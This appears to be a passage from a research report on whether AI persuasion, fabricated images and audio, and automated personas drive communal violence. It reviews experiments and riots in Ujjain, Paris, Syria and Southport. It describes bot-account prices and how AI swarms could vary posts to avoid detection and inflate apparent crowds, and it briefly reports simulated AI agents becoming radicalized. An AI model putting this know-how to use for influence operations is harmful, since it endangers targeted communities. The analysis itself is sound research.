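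### Dislike, approval of violence and action

Researchers who study dislike have mostly tried to reduce it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans chatted with a bot that played a supporter of the other political party, and afterwards felt warmer towards that party than people who had chatted with a bot about cats and dogs. A model that can reduce animosity by contradicting a stereotype can perhaps increase it by confirming one. The conspiracy experiments make this more plausible, because the model was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. But dislike of a group may not change in the same way as belief in a theory that someone was already unsure about.

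*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing attitudes to violence. Six to eight days after the American activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, the study recruited 1,042 people who believed conspiracy theories about the killing. It randomly assigned them to a conversation with a model meant to talk them out of their theories, a list of facts to read, or a conversation with a model about an unrelated subject. Belief fell by about 7 points among those whose theories the model disputed, compared with those who discussed an unrelated subject. Support for political violence did not change, averaging 12.1 in the former group and 12.0 in the latter, but both averages were so close to the bottom of the scale that there was almost no room for a fall. Because the study used the model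 to calm people down, it is also weak evidence of what an inciting model would do.

Researchers can measure support for violence more directly, at least with human-written text. In the Danish experiments in *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, non-Muslims who had read that Muslims endorsed violence expressed hostile attitudes themselves, including support for violence. The researchers then told Muslim participants about this reaction and measured their violent intentions. An inciter who claims that the other side is preparing to attack is trying to start the same cycle. A version of this experiment with machine-written text would be fairly easy to run, and researchers would learn more about incitement from it than from another study of policy opinions.

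In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele and colleagues (2024) had experts judge the authenticity of machine-written extremist text in the style of Islamic State magazines and of forums for incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The experts often could not tell it from the real thing, but the study didn't test whether the text would persuade anyone.

The best evidence on whether models can move people to act concerns petitions and donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing counted only if participants went to another website and entered their name and email address. They were more likely to sign than people who had talked to a model about something neutral,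 by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second study it was 0.18. With so few data points, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

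This second finding fits the field studies of radio and social media, in which propaganda did most harm among people who were already hostile. A model might therefore do more damage by urging on people who already hate a group than by persuading others to hate it. But a 20-point effect on petition signatures is no guide to the effect on attacks, because signing takes a minute and carries no risk, while someone who joins an attack may be hurt, arrested or recognised by the victims' families.

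### The dispute over dehumanization

Comparing people to vermin or disease is one of the best-known features of genocidal propaganda, and a model without safeguards can produce endless variations on it. How much this matters depends on whether such comparisons contribute to violence. The traditional view is that they enable killing because people are less inhibited about harming someone they don't regard as fully human. Other researchers think dehumanizing language mostly accompanies hatred that has other causes, or helps killers justify their actions afterwards.

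Rai, Valdesolo and Graham argued in 2017 that the effect of dehumanizing victims depends on the killer's motive. In five experiments, it increased violence for gain but not violence that people considered morally right. They explain in *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that a robber who shoots someone for money doesn't want the victim to suffer, and finds it easier to shoot if the victim seems less than human. Someone who wants revenge needs a victim who can think and feel, and so can deserve punishment. FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication, from 2024, in its entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*.

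Communal violence usually involves both a desire for gain and a desire to punish. People who want their neighbours' land or shops may find dehumanizing language useful. A crowd that believes it is punishing child-killers doesn't need such language, and a false accusation would do more to mobilize that crowd.

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for dehumanization in passages about Jews from 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda published between 1927 and 1945. They counted words that attribute experience, the ability to feel (such as "hurt" and "enjoy"), and words that attribute agency, the ability to reason and act on purpose (such as "plan" and "think"). They reasoned that if dehumanization helps to enable killing, such words would become rarer before the Holocaust, whose start they put at July 1941.

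Experience words became rarer before that date, while passages from the same material that were not about Jews showed the opposite trend. Agency words stayed roughly level until the mass killing began, then increased, especially words for planning and malice. The propaganda increasingly presented Jews as cunning enemies rather than as creatures without feelings. Landry and colleagues suggest that this may have helped reassure executioners traumatised by shooting civilians, or may have reflected growing fear as Germany began to lose the war.

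The first trend is what the traditional view predicts, and the second looks more like justification. Neither is strong evidence, because only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, far more months were missing before July 1941 than after it, and many of the effects were small. Even a clear decline in experience words would not show that the propaganda's readers became more willing to kill, since the writers' attitudes could have hardened along with government policy.

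Over (2021), in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, rejects much of the traditional view of dehumanization. Over argues that even in the most extreme cases, people do not treat their victims as they would treat the animals they compare them to, and that they deny victims some human qualities while crediting them with others. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over was attacking a straw man and ignoring much of the evidence. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, thought Over had asked useful questions but exaggerated the claims of the traditional view.

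In an experiment reported in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), 208 British participants read comments about two fictional political parties, one of which the comments repeatedly compared to animals. Participants were more willing to harm that party, scoring 58.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 47.3 for the other. They saw its members as having worse traits of every kind, including human ones such as arrogance and corruption, but not as lacking distinctively human traits. Participants who thought worse of the party were also more willing to harm it.

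That last link is less informative than it looks, because thinking badly of a party and wanting to restrict it are almost the same attitude. "Harm" here meant actions such as signing a petition to dissolve the party or limiting its funding. The experiment does give fairly good evidence that animal comparisons can make people more willing to accept harm without making them think of the targets as less human.

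Dehumanizing language probably does some harm of its own, at least by making a group more disliked, but the evidence that it starts killing is weak. If it doesn't, a model that writes only about the other group's crimes and plans could be as dangerous as one that calls its members vermin. And if dehumanizing language mainly justifies violence afterwards, using models to produce large amounts of it would do less to start a massacre than to keep one going, by making killers and bystanders more comfortable with the killing.

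### Paid participants and frightened towns

Nearly all participants in the persuasion experiments were British or American adults taking paid surveys in countries at peace. The effects on people in a frightened town might be much smaller or much larger.

The main reason to expect smaller effects outside surveys is that surveys guarantee attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, in a survey at the end, moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Four in ten people given the persuasive chatbot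 never saw it mention basic income. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was far smaller than that of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full argument.

This is a good reason to discount the survey results for ordinary propaganda, which most people scroll past. It applies less to the hours after a killing, when people are looking for news.

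People in a tense town may also have heard the same accusations for years, so a new message may have less effect on them. In the paraphrasing experiment, Dash and colleagues found that the posts changed participants' estimates of other people's beliefs less when the participants already knew the subject well.

The experiments could understate the danger for several reasons. A participant in London has no reason to fear an attack that night, can check a claim against many news sources, and gets the claim from a stranger instead of a cousin. Support for violence is so low in calm countries that a survey can hardly detect a change. An average can also miss the few people who would join an attack. If 50 men in a town of 50,000 would do so after reading a rumour, that is one person in a thousand. An experiment as large as that of Goldstein and colleagues would include about eight such people,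 too few to noticeably change the average.

To settle the question, researchers would have to choose towns close to violence, randomly send some of them machine-written incitement and the others human-written incitement or nothing, and count the attacks. No ethics board could approve this, because if the propaganda worked, people would be hurt, most likely people who had never agreed to take part. Existing studies deal with a much milder version of the problem by telling participants afterwards that the material was false, but that wouldn't undo a riot. Goldstein and colleagues also had a second board consider the risks to society as well as to participants.

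Some researchers have used simulations in which AI agents stand in for people. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), agents that other agents had tried to persuade became more hostile to their opponents and more willing to go to war. After about ten exchanges, they were also slightly more supportive of violent protest than agents in a control group. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), simulated agents used more hateful language when they faced a threat, but their earlier bias against the other group did not predict such language. These results can suggest what to test in people. But the agents have no families to protect or neighbours to fear, and they may only be repeating accounts of conflict from their training text.

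A natural experiment would be more convincing. The German study of Facebook used server faults, and researchers could similarly use outages of an AI service, or cases where a model becomes fluent in one language a year before it becomes fluent in a neighbouring one. If attacks changed only where models had become useful to propagandists, that would be evidence of an effect. Researchers would first need to know who was using the models and for what, which AI companies can see only for the models they run themselves.

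## Fabricated images, voices and video as triggers of violence

Crowds usually form because people hear that something has just happened, such as a murder, a rape or the destruction of a shrine, and rarely because of an argument. The news is often false or exaggerated, and a picture, video or recording often appears to confirm it. Synthetic media make this apparent proof easier to produce, but inciters could already produce it with very little effort by putting a false caption on old footage. The recent unrest that people have blamed on AI also had other causes.

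### Why riots follow a specific outrage

Hostility between two groups can last for decades without a riot. In *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), the political scientist Donald Horowitz compared about 150 riots in some 50 countries. A triggering event usually came shortly before the violence, and rumours often exaggerated the event or invented one. Most of these rumours were about aggression by the other group, often of a kind that is hard to check, such as poisoned water.

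News of an outrage gives people a reason to act immediately, which general propaganda rarely does, however hostile. It also reaches everyone at about the same time, so people who are angry can guess that their neighbours are too.

A picture makes a claim harder to doubt, but people have rioted and killed without one. The Mandalay riots of 2014 followed a rumour, and the posts that preceded the killing of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia accused him without offering proof. People probably need less proof from a relative or a cleric than from an unfamiliar account. If so, fabricated proof is most useful to people the local community doesn't already trust, including outsiders.

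### Old footage with a new caption

In August 2013, three young men died in violence between Hindus and Muslims in a village in Muzaffarnagar district, northern India. A video then spread that seemed to show a Muslim mob beating two of them, both Hindus, to death. The footage was real, but it showed a lynching in Sialkot, Pakistan, about three years earlier. More than 60 people died in the riots that followed, and around 50,000 fled their homes. The video can't have been the only cause, since the three deaths were real and local leaders held large meetings before the worst of the violence.

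Whoever first misused the video only had to find it and write a new caption, which might take half an hour. An image generator can turn a typed description into a picture within seconds on an ordinary laptop or phone, as the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* explains. But saving half an hour makes little difference if a rumour takes most of a night to bring out a crowd.

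A bigger advantage of synthetic media is that their makers can fit them to the story. When someone reuses old footage, a viewer may notice that the police uniforms or shop signs are wrong. A generated picture can show a particular mosque in ruins while the mosque is still standing. It also has no original for a fact-checker to find. People exposed the Muzaffarnagar video by tracing it to Pakistan, whereas exposing a generated image depends on a visible mistake, a hidden watermark or somebody who can go to the place and check.

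A generated image can also be less convincing than old footage. It may show a local mosque with the wrong number of minarets, which residents would notice immediately. Dozens of people will have filmed a real clash on their phones, so an inciter can cut the first half of a genuine video and show only the other side's blows.

### Ujjain, September 2026

Ujjain, a Hindu pilgrimage city in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, is widening a road through its old quarter before the 2028 Simhastha, a festival that draws enormous crowds. The scheme affects more than 80 religious and commercial buildings, according to the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026). One is the Shahi Masjid, a mosque at least a century old.

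The mosque's managers went to court to stop the city from demolishing part of it, and complained that the city was treating them differently from others. On 9 September a High Court judge dismissed their petitions, rejected the complaint, and wrote that the mosque's managers were obstructing the road by raising one dispute after another (The New Indian Express, *MP High Court allows partial demolition of Shahi Masjid in Ujjain*, 2026).

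Protests began on Saturday 26 September. Overnight into Monday 28 September, the mosque committee and Muslim religious leaders agreed with the administration that the committee would remove the affected part itself, and the protesters at the site went home, according to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026). A lawyer for the committee said the administration had first wanted to push the mosque's edge back by 9.5 feet and settled for three. The administration also promised replacement shops and agreed to relocate the large minaret, IANS's *MP* (2026) reports.

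On Monday morning the city's qazi, its senior Muslim cleric, released a video supporting the agreement and asking people to stay at home. The committee started work at its own expense. But a few hours after the agreement, a group of women blocked a road about five kilometres from the city centre, and men gathered in a lane about 100 metres from the mosque. At around 9.30, when police tried to disperse the men, groups of mostly young people began throwing stones from the narrow lanes. Police used tear gas and batons.

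*Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026) reports that six police officers were injured and received first aid. That count doesn't include protesters, although the police used force against them. Police opened a case against ten people that day, and described five of them as social media influencers. By 1 October there were eight cases against 34 people, of whom police had arrested 24. Police had also got more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026).

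Police said misleading posts and AI-made pictures and videos had helped cause the unrest. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), police said posts falsely claimed the administration was demolishing the whole mosque and urged people to go there and stop it. Some posts compared the work to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992.

The case over the posts uses sections of India's criminal code on promoting enmity between groups, insulting religious beliefs and spreading false information or rumours that create hatred. It also uses a section that makes people who act with a common intention jointly responsible. All of these sections apply equally to posts made without AI.

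### What drew the crowd in Ujjain

The claim that AI images played a part comes from the police, who had good reasons to look for inciters but also had to explain why 2,500 officers hadn't prevented a riot. On 1 October they were still trying to find out who had made the inflammatory material. To show that the images drew the crowd, investigators would need to know when each one appeared, how many people in Ujjain saw it and whether any of them then went to the mosque.

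Police said that some accounts had used AI to invent content, but three of the posts they described were simple calls to gather that needed no AI. Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) describes a video, posted on Monday morning, in which a man said that police had arrived with excavators and that everyone should come quickly. Another post, from 27 September, asked people to gather at the square by the mosque, and a third called them to the mosque at two in the morning.

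The excavators were also real. They had stood ready on Sunday night, and the administration reportedly withdrew them after the agreement, so the video may have been a few hours out of date. Someone who had protested at the weekend, gone home and then seen it could reasonably have thought the administration had broken its word.

People had begun gathering at the mosque on Sunday night, before Monday morning's posts. Some also rejected the agreement. The state president of AIMIM, a mainly Muslim political party, accused unnamed people of bargaining away the mosque to protect their own businesses. Police said that young men had come from outside the city to cause trouble. Any of this could have contributed to the unrest, and someone who knew that only a strip of the building would be removed could still have wanted to stop the work.

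The comparison with the Babri Masjid may have mattered more than any picture. In 1992 the state government assured India's Supreme Court that it would protect that mosque, but a crowd destroyed it anyway. A Muslim who remembered this might not have believed officials who promised to take only a few feet. Accounts of the size also differed. The administration described a piece about nine feet by four, while *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* (Batta, 2026) reports that the protest was over 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room.

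By 1 October, part of a 120-foot minaret had fallen on the mosque during the work, damaging more of the building than planned. Nobody was hurt, and the district's chief administrator said it was an accident. The collapse doesn't make the earlier posts true, but it shows that the fear behind them wasn't absurd.

AI images may well have brought some people out, or made them angrier when they arrived. But some kind of confrontation seems likely even without the images, because a mosque was losing part of its structure, a court case had failed, there had been two days of protest, and people had urged others to come in several ordinary videos. The fighting was also between protesters and police, so Ujjain was more a riot over a communal dispute than an attack by one community on another.

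Ujjain also suggests that a quick and trusted denial may not stop a rumour. The qazi had standing in the community, knew the facts and spoke out the same morning. His appeal may have kept many people at home, but a few hundred who ignored it would have been enough for a riot.

### An alleged attack in Paris

The images that spread during France's unrest of October 2026 are better documented, because several newsrooms examined them. On 17 October, protests over the cost of living led to clashes and looting. A police and justice commentator said live on the television channel BFMTV that a police source had described an attack on a couple aged around 80 near the Place de la République in Paris. Pictures of the supposed victims then circulated on social media. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) cites a finding by the broadcaster TF1 Info that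 one post on X had more than 3 million views by 19 October.

The pictures were AI-generated. TF1 Info and the Spanish fact-checker Newtral ran some of them through OpenAI's verification tool, which detected signals that AI had made them. Another Spanish service, EFE Verifica, found Google's invisible SynthID watermark in the picture it checked. France 24's Observers team traced one picture to a montage on the website Infos-Israel.news, which had labelled it as AI content, but people seem to have shared the picture as evidence anyway.

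None of these checks could establish whether the attack took place, because proving that a picture is fake only removes one piece of evidence for the story. The Paris prosecutor's office told TF1 Info on 19 October that it had no information to support the allegation, and urged caution. A couple may still have been attacked without the prosecutor knowing.

AI didn't start the rumour, because the story was on television before the pictures existed. The pictures gave people something to look at and share. Far-right accounts then added unsupported claims, in words rather than images, about the victims' religion and the attackers' identities. These claims turned an alleged crime during a riot into an alleged crime by one group against another. A similar sequence occurred during the 2024 riots in England, when false claims about a killer's identity spread along with AI images.

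The unrest was already under way when the pictures appeared, and EconoTimes mentions no attack that resulted from them. The pictures show how quickly fabricated evidence can reach a large audience when people are looking for news. But 3 million views of a post are weak evidence of how many viewers believed it, and most of them were probably nowhere near a riot.

### The recording that preceded attacks on Druze in Syria

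In late April 2025, an audio clip of a man insulting the Prophet Muhammad spread in Syria. People attributed it to a cleric from the Druze, a religious minority. Sunni gunmen then attacked Jaramana, a Damascus suburb where many Druze live, and fighting spread to other Druze areas over the following days. About 100 people died, according to the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group.

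The cleric denied making the recording, and Syria's interior ministry said its initial investigation had cleared him. Many people have since called the clip fabricated, and some have assumed that AI made it, though no public forensic analysis appears to have established this. Even if the voice wasn't the cleric's, another man could have recorded the insult and somebody could have added the cleric's name, by mistake or on purpose.

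Voice cloning software can imitate a person from a short sample of their speech, and it could have made such a clip in 2025. But it would hardly have been necessary, because few of the gunmen are likely to have known what this cleric sounded like, and almost any man with the right accent would have convinced them. Cloning is more useful for imitating someone whose voice the audience already knows, such as a president or a famous preacher.

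Whatever its origin, the recording can't explain the violence by itself. Syria had just come out of a long civil war, its new government and Druze militias distrusted each other, and armed men were easy to find. In March 2025, gunmen had killed many hundreds of civilians from another minority, the Alawites. In a country with a trusted police force, an insult from an obscure cleric might have led only to angry comments.

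The Syrian case is therefore good evidence that a short audio clip can precede mass killing, but very weak evidence about AI. Counting it as a deepfake case makes AI look more dangerous than the known facts support.

### Images that don't need to fool anyone

Much AI-made hate imagery isn't presented as evidence of anything. For a study published in September 2025, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, collected 1,326 AI-generated images and videos targeting Muslims in India. They came from 297 public accounts posting in Hindi and English on X, Instagram and Facebook between May 2023 and May 2025. The researchers chose accounts that had many followers and regularly posted hateful content.

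They sorted most of the posts into four categories:

- conspiracy theories, for example that Muslims sabotage trains;
- exclusion and dehumanization, including pictures of Muslims as snakes in skullcaps;
- sexualized pictures of Muslim women;
- violence made attractive or amusing, for example by drawing the destruction of the Babri Masjid in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

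The posts received 27.3 million "engagements" in total, but 24.5 million of them were views, nearly all on X. The other 2.8 million or so were likes, comments and shares. Instagram had the most of these per post, at about 4,000, compared with about 1,500 on X and 400 on Facebook. Sexualized pictures of Muslim women had the most engagement of any category, at 6.7 million, though views could also have affected that ranking, since a category with more posts on X would score higher.

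Such posts were rare before mid-2024. They then became much more common, with peaks in September 2024, when the story about trains was circulating, and in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were popular. The researchers reported 187 posts to the platforms for breaking their rules, and only one had been removed by the time they published.

The study doesn't show that AI increased the total amount of anti-Muslim material. It counted only AI-generated posts, and some of these may have replaced pictures that the same people would previously have made with Photoshop. In a passage quoted by Scroll, the report calls AI an acceleration of photoshopping and crude meme-making rather than a break with them. The volume is also modest, at between four and five posts per account over two years, from accounts the researchers chose for being prolific in hate. The study didn't examine whether anyone who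 saw the pictures became more hostile or violent.

Much of the public debate about synthetic media is about deception, but synthetic media also includes cartoons, which a viewer can't mistake for a photograph of a crime. Daepp and colleagues questioned the emphasis on deception in *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate work from the similarly titled study of DCWeekly. They interviewed people who make political content with AI in India, such as influencers, consultants and advertisers, and people who try to counter propaganda in India and Taiwan, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials.

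The researchers found that the Indian creators used AI mainly to persuade rather than deceive. The creators often made their use of AI obvious, because passing off a fake as real could get them into legal trouble or damage their reputation. AI helped them mostly by making it faster to work across languages and formats. The researchers proposed classifying such material by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. A deepfake meant to start a riot is a hidden attack, one of the four resulting categories.

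Interviews are a good way to learn how professionals work, but they are likely to miss the people who matter most for violence. Someone who wants a mosque burned down and posts anonymously has much less to lose by lying than a consultant with clients and a reputation to protect, and is unlikely to agree to an interview. Consultants may also have understated how often they deceive people.

Obviously fabricated images and those that pass as real probably contribute to violence in different ways. A cartoon of Muslims as snakes is unlikely to bring out a crowd, because people won't take it as news of a recent crime. It could make contempt seem normal and funny over months or years, although the evidence that dehumanizing images start killings is weak. A fake photograph of a burning temple may have no effect on most days but a large effect in the few hours after a real fight between Hindus and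 Muslims.

### The liar's dividend

Synthetic media can also help people who have committed atrocities dismiss genuine evidence as fake. *Deep Fakes* (2019), by the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, called this the liar's dividend. When people know that anyone can fake a convincing video, a denial that would once have seemed ridiculous becomes plausible. The liar doesn't need to make a fake or even use AI. Such denials should work better as the public hears more about deepfakes, so well-meant warnings may add to the problem.

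In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work for politicians. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal, and some then saw the politician claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiments predate widespread realistic AI video, and people may trust video less now. Supporters of the killers in a massacre also have much stronger reasons to disbelieve the evidence than supporters of a politician who made an embarrassing remark.

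During the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, people dismissed images of the dead on both sides as fake. Israel's government published a photograph of a burned body that it said was a baby's. Social media users ran it through a free AI detector, which wrongly labelled it as AI-generated, and many people then called the photograph a fake. Experts who examined it found no sign of AI. Two months later, The Jerusalem Post published an article claiming that a dead Palestinian baby in a video was a doll, and then withdrew it. That false claim did not depend on AI, and neither did the invented lynching in Muzaffarnagar.

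Denial was already easy, and AI has made it more believable. Leaders who don't want to intervene can say they are waiting for the evidence to be authenticated. Attackers may worry less about being filmed. People in the attackers' own community, who might have been ashamed by a real video, have an easy reason not to watch it. These effects on violence are plausible, but no study seems to have measured them in a communal conflict.

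Some evidence is harder to dismiss than a single clip. When several people film the same event from different angles, anyone who calls the footage fake has to claim that all of them are lying, and investigators can compare the buildings and shadows with satellite pictures. UN investigators used account records and internet addresses to link the Facebook pages in Myanmar to the army, and calling a post a deepfake would not refute that evidence. But this work takes weeks or months, so it can help a court convict someone but comes too late for a frightened family deciding the same night whether to believe a video.

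Officials can also use the suspicion of AI to avoid discussing the grievance behind a riot. If they blame only deepfakes, they can focus on finding the people who made them and avoid discussing a dispute over a mosque. The police in Ujjain may have been entirely right about the AI images, but fact-checking those images could not resolve people's objections to the demolition.

Fake pictures can discredit a true story. If somebody did attack an elderly couple in Paris on 17 October, the pictures have made the couple harder to believe.

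## Spreading the call and gathering people

To spread a call to violence, an inciter needs accounts, an audience and voices that the audience trusts. To gather a crowd, somebody has to set a time, a place and a target, and potential participants must believe that others will come too. AI has made some of the work of spreading a call very cheap. It would probably help much less with gathering people, judging by the 2024 riots in England. A mob answered one man's call to gather at a mosque in Southport, but almost nobody answered his call to gather at 39 other places eight days later.

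### What fake accounts cost

Most platforms make new users enter a code sent by text message, to check that a person with a phone is signing up. Vendors with large stocks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the codes' prices. In the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. It cost $4.93 in Japan, because of the price of SIM cards and rules on photo ID.

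Prices also vary by platform. The global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A thousand X accounts would cost about $100 if every verification worked, but many fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. At the 21 per cent rate, without refunds, the thousand X accounts would cost about $480.

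WhatsApp and Telegram accounts probably cost more because they show a phone number, so an account that poses as a neighbour needs a local number. In the month before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The researchers suspect that influence operations were buying accounts. They found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another without users noticing.

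A new account has no followers, but vendors also sell fake views and comments. A 2022 study found that about ten euros bought some 90,000 views or 200 comments. Fake views may lead a platform's ranking system to treat a post as popular, or a passing reader to think it is. The main expense used to be the staff needed to make hundreds of accounts behave like different people for months.

### Automated personas and the swarms argument

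A language model can do much of that work. It can give each account its own biography and style, remember earlier conversations and answer replies. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the best-known warning about where this could lead. It describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little supervision and can work across platforms.

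Older networks of bots tended to post the same text at the same time, which made them fairly easy to detect. Agents with different posting patterns would be harder to spot. They could also find the communities most open to a message, test many versions of it and keep the ones that worked.

The article mainly warns that a thousand apparently independent accounts could create a false consensus, which would influence people because they judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. It also suggests that swarms could push people to act from the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins. This claim matters more for communal violence, but the article covers it much more briefly. According to the article, all these harms depend on how platforms and governments behave.

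During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say this illustrates the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the agency may have lacked readers rather than staff to write posts, and a swarm would start with the same problem. In the eight-week experiment with a stealthily persuasive chatbot, even regular contact hardly changed people's views.

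*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of Africa, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Its four levels of capability help separate what people have observed from what they have only simulated or imagined.

| Level | What the AI does | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and rewords messages for human operators | Observed, as at DCWeekly and CopyCop |
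| Coordinated personas | Gives many accounts different identities, largely under human direction | Observed in part. Researchers found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI for automated conversations |
| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | Simulated, as in the tests by Olejnik and colleagues on artificial users |
| Goal-revising swarms | Changes the campaign's intermediate aims and reassigns tasks | Speculative |

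The Africa study predicts that operations combining people and models will come before autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge, fluent language and an established reputation, while models would draft, translate and increase the volume of messages. This seems right for communal conflicts, where the most useful accounts belong to real people who already have an audience for machine-written messages, such as a known preacher.

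A swarm can't directly reach people who are offline. About 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025. But the people who are online include journalists, teachers and religious leaders. If they mistake a false consensus for public opinion and repeat it on the radio or in a sermon, their listeners have no sign that it began with fake accounts.

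### Why people wait for others

Someone who would join an attack in a crowd of a hundred may stay home if they expect to be alone in the street. People like this must see the call and also know that everyone else has seen it. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

Suppose five men would each attack a shop if at least three of the others came. If each hears the call privately, none knows whether the others have heard it, so they all stay at home. If they hear it together at a meeting, each knows that the others heard it, and an attack becomes possible, though they may still doubt one another and stay at home.

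People also differ in how many others must join a riot before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a person's threshold. In an imaginary crowd of ten people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first person starts alone, the second joins, then the third, until all ten are rioting.

If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person goes out and nobody follows. The two groups would look almost identical in a survey of their attitudes, but only the original group riots.

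Fake personas could enlarge a crowd without making anyone hate the victims more, an effect that experiments on persuasion would miss. In the second group, one invented person who promises to come would raise the expected crowd from one to two. The two people with a threshold of 2 would then go, and the others would follow. This works only if people believe a stranger's promise. Where most people need fifty companions, one promise does nothing, and anyone who arrives to find an empty street will probably distrust the next call.

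Thresholds would also help explain why militia violence in Rwanda rose sharply once most of a village could hear RTLM, and why social media in Russian cities was linked especially to attacks by groups.

### The riots in England

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old stabbed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice Da Silva Aguiar, to death at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The police did not name the suspect, who was a minor. Posts on X soon gave an invented name that sounded Muslim and said the attacker was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. A website that looked like a news outlet repeated the claim.

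Police said on the day of the attack that the suspect had been born in Cardiff, and on 30 July they said that the name was wrong. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish the real one. Some of the worst riots happened the weekend after that. The false name may well have helped to start the violence, but by then many of the rioters were angry about immigration and Islam in general, which a correction about one man did not address.

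People also shared AI-made pictures. One showed bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them holding a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. It was plainly an illustration, so it did not look like evidence for the rumour. It may have made the accusation more memorable, but its effect on turnout is unknown.

People who already had large followings did much of the spreading, and a fake account bought for ten cents would not have had their reach. Andrew Tate, an influencer with millions of followers, told them that an illegal migrant had carried out the attack. Tommy Robinson, Britain's best-known far-right activist, posted about the unrest from abroad.

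The first call to gather came from a little-known man whom the anti-racist campaign group HOPE not hate identified as Andrew McIntyre, a 39-year-old neo-Nazi who drove a taxi at night (Davis, 2025, *Twisted Firestarter*). Within hours of the killings, McIntyre had announced a demonstration for the following evening on a Southport street with a mosque on it. He promoted it on TikTok and through a new Telegram channel called Southport Wake Up. *From Disinformation to Violence* notes that Telegram users have to know a channel's name or address to find it, so he depended on people sharing the channel elsewhere.

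The crowd that came targeted the mosque, and more than 50 police officers were injured. Police arrested McIntyre there for carrying a knife and released him on bail the next afternoon. He immediately returned to Telegram and named two mosques in Liverpool. On 4 August, mobs tried to burn down hotels housing asylum seekers in Rotherham and Tamworth. On 5 August, he published a list of 39 places across England, mostly the offices of asylum services, for people to attack on the evening of 7 August.

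HOPE not hate traced 168 of McIntyre's accounts, partly by searching for an unusual spelling. He had used many of them for only a day or two. The group gave his identity to the police, who arrested him on 9 August. *Taxi driver jailed for social media posts inciting Southport riots* (Ahmed, 2025) reports that a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison.

His calls are useful to compare because he wrote them all, at almost no cost. They include an earlier series from 2023, when he tried to restart a riot outside an asylum hotel in Knowsley, near Liverpool.

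| McIntyre's call | What followed |
|---|---|
| Knowsley, successive Fridays in early 2023 | A dozen people at most |
| Southport, 30 July 2024 | A riot that targeted the mosque |
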